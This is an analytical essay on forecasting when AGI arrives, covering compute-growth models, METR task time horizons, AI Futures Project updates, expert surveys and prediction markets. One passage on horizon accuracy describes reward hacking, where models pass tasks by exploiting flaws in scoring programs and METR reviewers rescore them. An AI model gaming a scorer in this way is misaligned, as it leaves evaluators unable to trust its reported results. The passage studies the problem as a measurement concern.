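Without help from AI, he expected effective compute to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, because developers could give the largest run a rising share of the world's chips. Once that share stopped rising, growth would fall to about 0.4 orders a year. If the rising share supplies one of the four orders, the remaining growth has to supply three, so the whole gap takes 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 years, or roughly eight.

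A fuller simulation with more obstacles to investment lengthened this to 12 years. Adding automation by AI shortened it to five. When Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs, the median fell to about three years, with 80% of the runs between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median fell partly because the largest gaps do not fit with the lower estimates of what AGI requires.

His median year for AGI was 2043, compared with 2053 when he used Cotra's approach. He kept her distribution for the computing requirement, so the ten-year difference came entirely from faster growth and from using large amounts of computation to run trained AI systems. His model leaves out delays between building AI and deploying it, so its dates are earlier than when AI would be doing the work.

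### From computation to output

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, extends the chain to world economic output. Investment buys chips and research, which produce effective compute, and effective compute automates tasks. Automation raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

The link from computation to automation is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Let T be the effective compute needed to automate everything, C the amount in the largest training run, and f₀ the share of tasks already automated. If automation starts to rise D orders of magnitude below T, the share automated between that point and T is

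f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + D) / D

For example, with T at 10^36, D at 4 and f₀ at 5%, a run of 10^34 is halfway across the gap and automates 52.5% of tasks. Each further tenfold increase adds about 24 percentage points. More computation also lets the economy run more copies of the AI on each task it can do.

With its default inputs, the model produces growth far outside the historical record. Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a sceptical podcast episode by two economists, picked out its figure of 23% world growth in 2027. That growth comes from very heavy investment in AI. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, which is nearly a quarter of world output and about fifty times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project.

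That figure comes from an imaginary planner who controls the whole economy, wants to maximise consumption over time and, in the basic version, knows in advance how much computation full automation will take. Real investors have neither that control nor that knowledge. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Announcing GATE* that the huge immediate investment is unrealistic, and that the model lets AI replace people at every task without robots or other equipment. The model also leaves out progress in other technologies, which would make growth faster. Nobody invested close to $25 trillion in 2025, so the growth in the default run for 2027 would not follow even if the rest of the model were right. *GATE* is more useful for seeing how the inputs depend on each other than for predicting a date.

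### How the projected growth compares with actual growth

By 2025, forecasters could check several years of projections against data. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* drew on a comparison by John Crox and found that effective compute had been growing about 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra and Davidson had projected about 3.6-fold. Their estimates for spending and hardware prices were close. Their largest error was in algorithms, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved about threefold. Physical computation grew about 3.6-fold a year, partly because developers trained models for longer.

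Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 result fell by a factor of 44 over seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers find it easier to optimise for a narrow benchmark. Later research found instead that progress is faster on hard tasks at the frontier, where researchers have not yet used up the easy improvements.

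GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, so Davidson's 10^36 is 13 orders of magnitude higher. If compute grows 3.6 times a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, reaching 10^36 takes 13 / 0.56 = 23 years, which gives 2043. This matches Davidson's median partly by luck, since growth in his model speeds up over time. If compute grows 10.7 times a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, it takes 12.6 years, which gives 2033. The next table repeats this calculation for each anchor, with no ceiling on any of the trends.

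| Requirement (FLOP) | Year reached at 3.6 times a year | Year reached at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 (lifetime) | 2029 | 2025 |
| 10^32 (short horizon) | 2036 | 2029 |
| 10^33 (genome) | 2038 | 2030 |
| 3 × 10^34 (medium horizon) | 2041 | 2031 |
| 10^36 (Davidson) | 2043 | 2033 |
| 10^37 (long horizon) | 2045 | 2034 |
| 10^41 (evolution) | 2052 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, effective compute would pass even the evolution anchor before 2043, and Karnofsky considered that anchor very conservative. Effective compute has already passed the lifetime anchor without producing transformative AI, which is evidence against that anchor.

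With the newer data, Davidson's own model gives AGI around 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten. *Takeoff speeds update* reports a similar exercise with growth of about 12 times a year. It also lowers the requirement from 10^36 to about 10^32, on the grounds that AI could already automate perhaps 1–10% of the tasks in AI research. Its mean date for full automation is 2030, and its scenarios run from 2026 to 2035. Both results rest on Epoch AI's data, so they do not independently confirm each other.

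### How much to trust the requirement

Better data on growth cannot confirm the estimated computing requirement, and Cotra's anchors for it differ by a factor of ten trillion. The usual reply is that even huge errors move the date only modestly when growth is exponential. At the recent pace, a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by about a year. Astral Codex Ten adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. This reply is good as long as growth continues, but if growth fell to 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, the same error would shift the date by a decade.

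The brain may also be a poor guide to what a machine needs. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that, for a fixed computing budget, training data should grow in proportion to a network's parameters, faster than Cotra had assumed. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* inferred that evolution may have built brains larger than computation alone would justify, because an animal can get more data only by living longer or taking in information faster, and both are difficult. A much smaller network with much more data might do as well. Another commenter replied that people choose what to learn from, which may make them more efficient than any such network, so an estimate based on the brain could be too high or too low. Cotra allowed for some inefficiency by assuming a network about ten times the size of a brain.

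*Takeoff speeds update* works backwards from what AI can already do, without relying on comparisons with the brain. This is probably the better approach now that there are capable systems to observe, but it depends on judging what share of research tasks those systems can automate, and an estimate of 1–10% is rather vague.

A deeper objection is that computation alone doesn't produce skills. Developers also need researchers, experiments and, as Karnofsky stressed, a way to give the system an enormous number of attempts at the tasks that matter. Those attempts are easy to provide for predicting text and much harder to provide for running a laboratory. Even text could run short. One commenter compared the 22 trillion data points that Cotra's median model needed with an estimated 3.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of publicly available text. Audio, video and practice on tasks could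 supply more data.

Karnofsky replied that missing breakthroughs would undermine the forecast only if a growing, well-funded field could not make them over several decades. That reply was strong when the median was 2050, but it is weaker for a date of 2030, because faster growth in computation brings the threshold closer without giving researchers more time to solve the other problems.

Yudkowsky, by contrast, argued that some new approach would make the calculation obsolete and bring AGI sooner. Astral Codex Ten judged that no such shift had happened by 2026, and that progress had stayed smooth enough to measure with effective compute.

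### How long the growth can last

Much of the recent growth in computation has come from spending more money. Computation per dollar improves by only about 27% a year, so physical computation can grow 3.6 times a year only if the cost of the largest run grows about 2.8 times. At that rate, the cost would rise from $1 billion to $1 trillion in less than seven years. A trillion dollars is close to 1% of world output, the level at which Davidson capped spending, and developers could hardly spend much more unless AI were already earning enormous sums.

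The number of chips grows just as quickly. A run of 10^28 FLOP would occupy about 320,000 H100 chips at full speed for a year. At about $40,000 each, they would cost $13 billion. Each can draw up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would need about 0.2 gigawatts. A run of 10^31 FLOP would need a thousand times as many chips, or 320 million. Those would cost $13 trillion and need about 220 gigawatts, nearly half of average electricity use in the United States.

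Better chips would reduce all of these figures. *GATE*'s estimate of the physical limit for the current type of chip works out to about 200 times the H100's operations per unit of energy. At that limit, the larger run would need only about one gigawatt. Electricity is therefore more likely to slow growth in the next few years than to rule out large runs permanently.

Moving data between chips may be a harder limit. *GATE* cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that delays in moving data could severely restrict training between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. If the largest training run grew by a factor of 3.6 each year from GPT-3 onward, it would reach 10^28 FLOP in 2029 and 10^31 in 2034.

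Even forecasters with early dates expect growth in computing power to slow somewhat. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) projected that this growth would start slowing in about four years. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* allowed for slower growth in training computation and the number of human researchers, which pushed its projected period of very rapid AI progress back by roughly a year, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

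Under a harsher slowdown, in which physical computation stops growing in 2029 at 10^28 FLOP, the date would move from 2033 to 2037, still before 2043, if algorithms kept improving threefold a year. Algorithmic gains since 2020 would have brought effective compute to about 10^32.3 by 2029, leaving 3.7 orders of magnitude to Davidson's 10^36. At 0.48 orders a year, further gains would cover that distance in about eight years.

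But researchers need computers to test new algorithms, so progress in algorithms would probably slow as well. If the rate of progress fell by half, the date would be about 2045. A forecaster who expects computation to stall around 2030 could therefore predict a date before or after 2043, depending on how quickly algorithms improve without more chips. With a requirement of 10^32, the stall would not affect the date, because effective compute would reach that level just before the stall began.

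## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can do

Forecasters can extrapolate what AI systems are able to do, as well as the computing power used to develop them. For this they most often use data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. If time horizons keep growing as they have, AI will be doing software projects that would take a skilled human a year long before 2043. It is much less clear whether AI could then do most other work.

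### How METR measures a time horizon

The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and in the original set they ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience, asks them to finish as quickly as possible, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates. Each AI model attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results.

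METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. Written as odds, the curve has a simple form. If H is the 50% horizon, t is the length of the task and k measures how steeply success falls off, then

odds of success = (H / t)^k

A model with a 16-hour horizon and k = 1 has 1-to-1 odds of completing a 16-hour task, or a 50% chance. On a four-hour task its odds are 4 to 1, or 80%, so its 80% horizon is four hours. By the same formula, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

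A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents that succeed usually finish several times faster. METR leaves out work that people could easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for AI. METR originally put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

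### From four minutes to a working week

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 40 hours |

Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, took the first four figures from METR's chart. METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November it published results from a suite with much longer tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The figure for Astra is second-hand, from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relayed a report by The Information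 that the newest models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Estimates of the doubling time have fallen as more data has accumulated. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Forecasters have since tended to use about four months, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update.

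These numbers mostly cover different periods of the same record. From o1 to Astra, the horizon grew 60-fold in 21 months, doubling every 3.6 months. Starting from GPT-4 gives a doubling time of 4.6 months, and starting in 2019 includes several years of slower growth.

The trend has also held up on later data. OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached 40 hours in late 2027. If the report about Astra is right, the horizon reached that length about a year early. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 post on the blog Second Thoughts, argued that METR's paper offered little evidence about AGI except against the most aggressive forecasts. The argument against those forecasts relied on the seven-month trend and now looks weak.

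### How soon the trend reaches a year of work

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times 16 hours, or almost exactly seven doublings. The next table also starts from Astra's 40 hours, which leaves 5.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours in spring 2026 | From 40 hours in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years (end of 2027) | 1.4 years (early 2028) |
| 4 months | 2.3 years (summer 2028) | 1.9 years (summer 2028) |
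| 7 months | 4.1 years (spring 2030) | 3.3 years (end of 2029) |

All six dates fall at least twelve years before 2043. The horizon would still be under 2,000 hours in January 2043 only if the doubling time averaged more than 29 months from spring 2026 onward, about four times the slowest estimate. Even if the threshold were raised to 80,000 hours, roughly the work in a 40-year career, seven-month doublings would delay the date only to 2033.

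Computing power may grow more slowly from around 2030, which would probably slow the growth of horizons too. By then, even the seven-month trend would have reached tasks that take a person a working year. To doubt that AI will do year-long software tasks by 2043, one therefore has to expect the trend to slow sharply and soon. It is easier to accept the extrapolation but argue that such tasks don't represent the rest of people's work.

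### From a horizon to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has done the most to forecast dates from time horizons. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its original model, the group set the 80% horizon such a system would need, then calculated when developers would have enough effective compute to reach it.

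Choosing that horizon is largely a matter of judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his requirement from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With four-month doublings, this change brings the date forward by about six months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) said it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

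They also described strong disagreement over whether each doubling will take less time than the last. A person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so later doublings may need less new skill. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. METR found that an exponential trend fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which would also become infinite in finite time. The doubling time has shortened since 2019, but a single change of pace is weak evidence that it will keep shortening.

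These problems led Lifland and colleagues to add two other ways of setting the threshold, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which they prefer, on how much AI speeds up programmers. In a simplified version of the second, they assume that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. If U is the speed-up today, A the speed-up that corresponds to an automated coder and D the doubling time, then

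time to an automated coder = D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current speed-up of 2, a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. The formula gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. The current speed-up is the least certain of the three inputs. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4, which would move the date to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, which would move the date to spring 2030. METR thought its figure was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

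All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and the fast progress of early 2026 raised all three measures. The table shows how the team's overall median dates for an automated coder changed.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
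| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The medians don't show how uncertain two of the three forecasters were. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive after October 2070, and Halstead gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after January 2050. Both therefore saw a more than 10% chance of it arriving after 2043, even though it only has to replace programmers.

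The forecasts are also conditional on developers "going as fast as is technically feasible". A war, a regulation or a voluntary pause would make them too early without showing that the model was wrong. This matters more than it did when the group began, because in 2026 the head of Anthropic publicly called for a slower pace and several rival companies backed him, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

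In November the group moved its dates much earlier, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone, which is harder to reach than an automated coder, is the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

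Their own surprise is a reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given under 4% to a speed-up as large as the one they now inferred. They adjusted the forecast in a few days and warned that the modelling might contain errors. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Outsiders could not check the central estimate properly, because Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones noted in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)

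### How close reality has stayed to *AI 2027*

The group also estimates dates by checking an old forecast against events. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power.

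The grade has since risen. The group's preliminary figure in July was 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. The grade depends partly on the weighting of predictions. In February, averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, while averaging over categories gave 58–66%, and the group considered the second method better.

This is a good record for a forecast that many readers took for science fiction. But it covers the early part of the scenario, when people were still doing nearly all the research. The boldest claim, that AI would get from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, can't be tested yet, and staying close to schedule in 2025 is weak evidence for it.

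### How accurate the horizons are

METR needs tasks that a model fails to measure the model's ability, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Lee points out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 13 times the lower, a difference of 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Longer tasks should narrow such intervals, but they are expensive to test on people, and a suite can include only a limited number of them.

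Because there are few long tasks, decisions about cheating can also change a model's estimated time horizon substantially. AI models sometimes get a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and reviewers decide whether to change the score. Suppose a model passes 8 of 12 attempts at 30-hour tasks, and reviewers find that it cheated in three of the eight. Its success rate falls from 67% to 42%, so those tasks now put its 50% horizon below 30 hours instead of above.

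The human times are also uncertain. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticised METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of human testers. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) tested how much such problems could change the result. An error as large as the typical difference between testers could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

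This answers part of Witkin's objection. An error by a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so with four-month doublings it moves a date by only five months. An error that grows with the length of the task would be an exception. For example, if METR's better testers did the harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and the trend would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not check this because METR had not released the necessary data.

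Another possible distortion is that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's public data on 228 tasks, found that going from three to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. That could have made progress look too fast while models were improving within the easier range. But horizons took 21 months to rise from four minutes to 40, then only 14 months to rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours, so the easier range does not explain the recent acceleration.

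### Half the time is a low bar

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to the alarm over Mythos Preview in May 2026. He argued that a model that fails half the time is not reliable, and that METR had no data at 95% or 99% success rates. He added that much of the recent gain had probably come from conventional software around the models, such as code interpreters and checking tools, rather than from larger models. If so, more computing power may not continue the trend.

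METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow the same trend. It does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If METR is right, demanding higher reliability only delays the date. With k = 1, the 99% horizon is 99 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or 6.6 doublings behind. That is a delay of 2.2 years if horizons double every four months, or 3.9 years if they double every seven.

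Records of work inside AI companies give some reason to doubt that reliability keeps up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks on their own. The formula for the odds gives rough horizons for March and October if each range of task lengths is treated as a single task at its geometric midpoint.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
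|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely changed, because the agents improved most on long tasks that they still usually failed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Ramez Naam also calculated 16 minutes for OpenAI after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and found about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks to the same 80% level were 33 and 41 times higher. Part of the gap is expected, because METR's testers start each task without background knowledge, and an expert on the project might be up to ten times faster.

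For 2043, the growth rate matters much more than the gap. If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks keeps doubling every five months, it reaches 2,000 hours around the end of 2030. If the 80% horizon doubles every 19 months, as in the table, it gets there in about 2047. This is the only version of the extrapolation that gives a date after 2043, but it is extremely sensitive to small changes in the data. The 80% figures lie well outside the range of the four success rates, and if the October rate on the shorter tasks had been 47% instead of 46%, the date would be 2036. A few more rounds of the same data would be more useful than another year of benchmark scores.

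### Work that no program can score

Marcus made a more basic complaint about METR's method in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), arguing that human time is a strange way to rate difficulty for a machine. An AI can fail at some tasks that take a person seconds, such as simple spatial reasoning, and easily do others that would take a person very long. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) accepts that such tasks exist, but takes the clear trend across very different tasks as a sign that METR is measuring something real. It also points out that a program could check the answer to every task in the suite, and that developers can most easily train AI by trial and error on tasks of this kind.

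METR looked for the same trend in other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer, in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), although some of the data were weaker. Horizons grew exponentially in these fields too, but from very different levels, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. If horizons in some occupation are a thousand times shorter than in software, they need ten doublings to catch up, which takes about six years at seven months each. A date of 2030 for software then becomes 2036 for that occupation. The date would fall after 2043 only if horizons in that occupation also grew much more slowly.

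Time horizons also don't measure cost, which is part of the 2023 contest's definition of transformative AGI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. METR estimated the budget below which each AI was better value than human researchers. These budgets ranged from zero to $3,300. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement, so even the best models were competitive only for small gains.

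The extrapolation has the least data on tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports results from the open-ended tasks in METR's November suite. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the results did not surprise him. Scores can rise quickly once models start to succeed, as happened in software, but a forecaster cannot calculate a doubling time from zero successes.

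## What surveys, forecasting panels and prediction platforms say about dates

People can also estimate a date directly, by weighing whatever evidence they think matters. Surveys, forecasting panels and prediction platforms collect and combine these estimates. The answers can reflect factors that no model includes, but forecasters can share blind spots, and the wording of a question can change the answers by decades.

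In 1972, the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled the audience of a lecture series at University College London. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (2019), most of them thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. The median date in a later poll, which included conference participants from 2011 and 2012 and the hundred most-cited AI authors, was 2040. People at AGI conferences gave the earliest dates, so the results depended partly on who was asked.

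### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys since 2016. It asks researchers who publish at leading AI venues about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2023 contest used an easier test, which covered nearly all economically valuable tasks rather than every task.

| Answers collected | Respondents | Median year, all tasks | Years away | Median year, all occupations |
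|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

To get these medians, AI Impacts turns each person's answers into a curve of probability over time, averages the curves, and finds the year when the average reaches 50%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 round, also gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. AI Impacts published the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, almost two years after the respondents answered. The figures given here for that round come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

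The median for all tasks barely moved in the first six years. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* put it at 2059, which the later recalculation in the table changed to 2060. Between 2022 and 2023, the median moved 13 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two rounds, and researchers also gave earlier dates for many narrower milestones, which suggests that they had really changed their minds.

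Some of the change across the surveys could still come from asking different people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed authors from two conferences, whereas the latest round invited authors from six venues. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey that went back to some of the original respondents. Their combined median had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

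The response rate has also fallen, from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024, when AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the venues that supply the invitation list. The heads of these companies expect human-level AI much sooner, between 2026 and 2029 according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). If their staff broadly agree with them, a more complete sample would have an earlier median. Employees see the newest systems first, but their careers and the value of their shares depend on rapid progress, so including more of them might not make the forecast more accurate.

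The answers are more outdated than the two-year delay suggests, because the longest time horizon reportedly grew about 60-fold between December 2024 and September 2026. That growth would have given a respondent who expected slow progress good reason to reconsider.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asks some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. In the latest round, their median forecast for when machines could fully automate every occupation was 2098, which was 56 years later than the median for every task.

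The gap is hard to justify because occupations are made up of tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should therefore also be able to do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, describes the later date as requiring AI to be in economic use as well as capable. But the survey's question about occupations is also about feasibility, so slow adoption cannot properly explain the gap. AI Impacts says the cause is unclear.

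One plausible explanation is that "every task" is abstract, whereas "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons, nursery teachers and priests. Thinking of specific jobs may help respondents notice difficulties they would otherwise miss. It may also lead them to consider laws and customs that the question did not ask about. In either case, many respondents seem to have no single settled view of when machines could replace people, which readers cannot see from the median answer to only one of the questions.

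AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the questions about automating all tasks and all occupations, giving them equal weight. In the combined results, the typical expert gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance that it will be feasible by 2103. The middle half of the experts' estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

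This reanalysis also uses the median of the experts' probabilities for each date instead of the average. The two can differ widely when experts disagree this much. If three experts give 2%, 10% and 90% for the same date, the average is 34% but the median is 10%. With averaging, a confident minority can make the forecast date considerably earlier. Neither method is wrong, but the average can be 50% even when most of the experts think the event is quite unlikely.

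Forecasts of the same event can differ depending on how the question is asked. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asks some people for the year by which they would give the event a 50% chance, and others for its probability by a fixed year. Someone with consistent beliefs would give matching answers, but Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects can shift an estimate by 10 to 15 years, which is enough to move the latest median from 2042 to the mid-2050s.

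### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has much newer answers, collected between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also puts the same questions to superforecasters, people whose forecasts in tournaments have been unusually accurate.

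It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, or $125 an hour where a person costs $25. This definition sets a higher standard of work than the contest's, but it allows a higher running cost and doesn't require robots.

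The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, as judged by most panellists, would exist before 2100. If it did, the experts' median forecast for its arrival was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

The headline year of 2050 is therefore conditional, and the unconditional chance by then is only 40%. For an even chance overall, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%, which on a straight line between 2050 and 2065 happens in about 2057. For 2043, a straight line between the two earlier points gives

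25% + 25% × 3/11 = 32% by the end of 2042

and 80% of that is about 25%. If the superforecasters' dates have the same spread but fall three years earlier, their figure is about 31%. Both calculations multiply medians from separate questions, which need not give the median of what individual people believe. An expert who doubts that AGI will ever arrive may also tend to give late dates.

The panel is also forecasting its own future opinion, not AGI itself. The two can differ if panellists are slow to recognise AGI or quick to declare it. Researchers already disagree about whether AGI exists. In an online survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026, 22.3% thought it did, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. The survey used a looser definition of AGI, as a system that does a wide range of intellectual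 tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training.

Another 24.3% of those researchers expected AGI within two years, and 19.4% expected it within three to five. In total, two-thirds thought AGI already existed or would exist by about 2031. That figure is the share of a small sample who held this view, not the probability that AGI will exist by then. More than half also said that AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough, so some of those who expected AGI soon must have expected the breakthrough soon.

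Readers have already misread one of the Institute's questions. The Institute asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a rapid-progress scenario, and the average answer was 23%. Wladawsky-Berger reported this as a 23% chance of that scenario. But if everyone expects 23% of the panel to hold a view, the chance that a majority will hold it could be close to zero. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, the Institute corrected its own wording after a critic pointed out the difference.

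The Institute also asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to an effect comparable to that of agriculture and an 11% chance to one comparable to the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35% chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's, compared with about 22% for agreed AGI by the same year. Averages tend to exceed medians for questions like these, which may explain part of the difference. The rest suggests that some experts expect AI to transform society without passing the Institute's test for AGI, and a median AGI date would not reflect this.

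### Metaculus and the shift in dates

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post a probability or a date and revise it as news arrives. It has two long-running AGI questions, one about "weakly general" AI and one with a stricter test that includes robotics. Both measure capabilities, so neither requires AI to be cheap or widely used. On July 26, 2026, Metaculus showed August 2028 for the weaker test, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the stricter one, from about 1,900.

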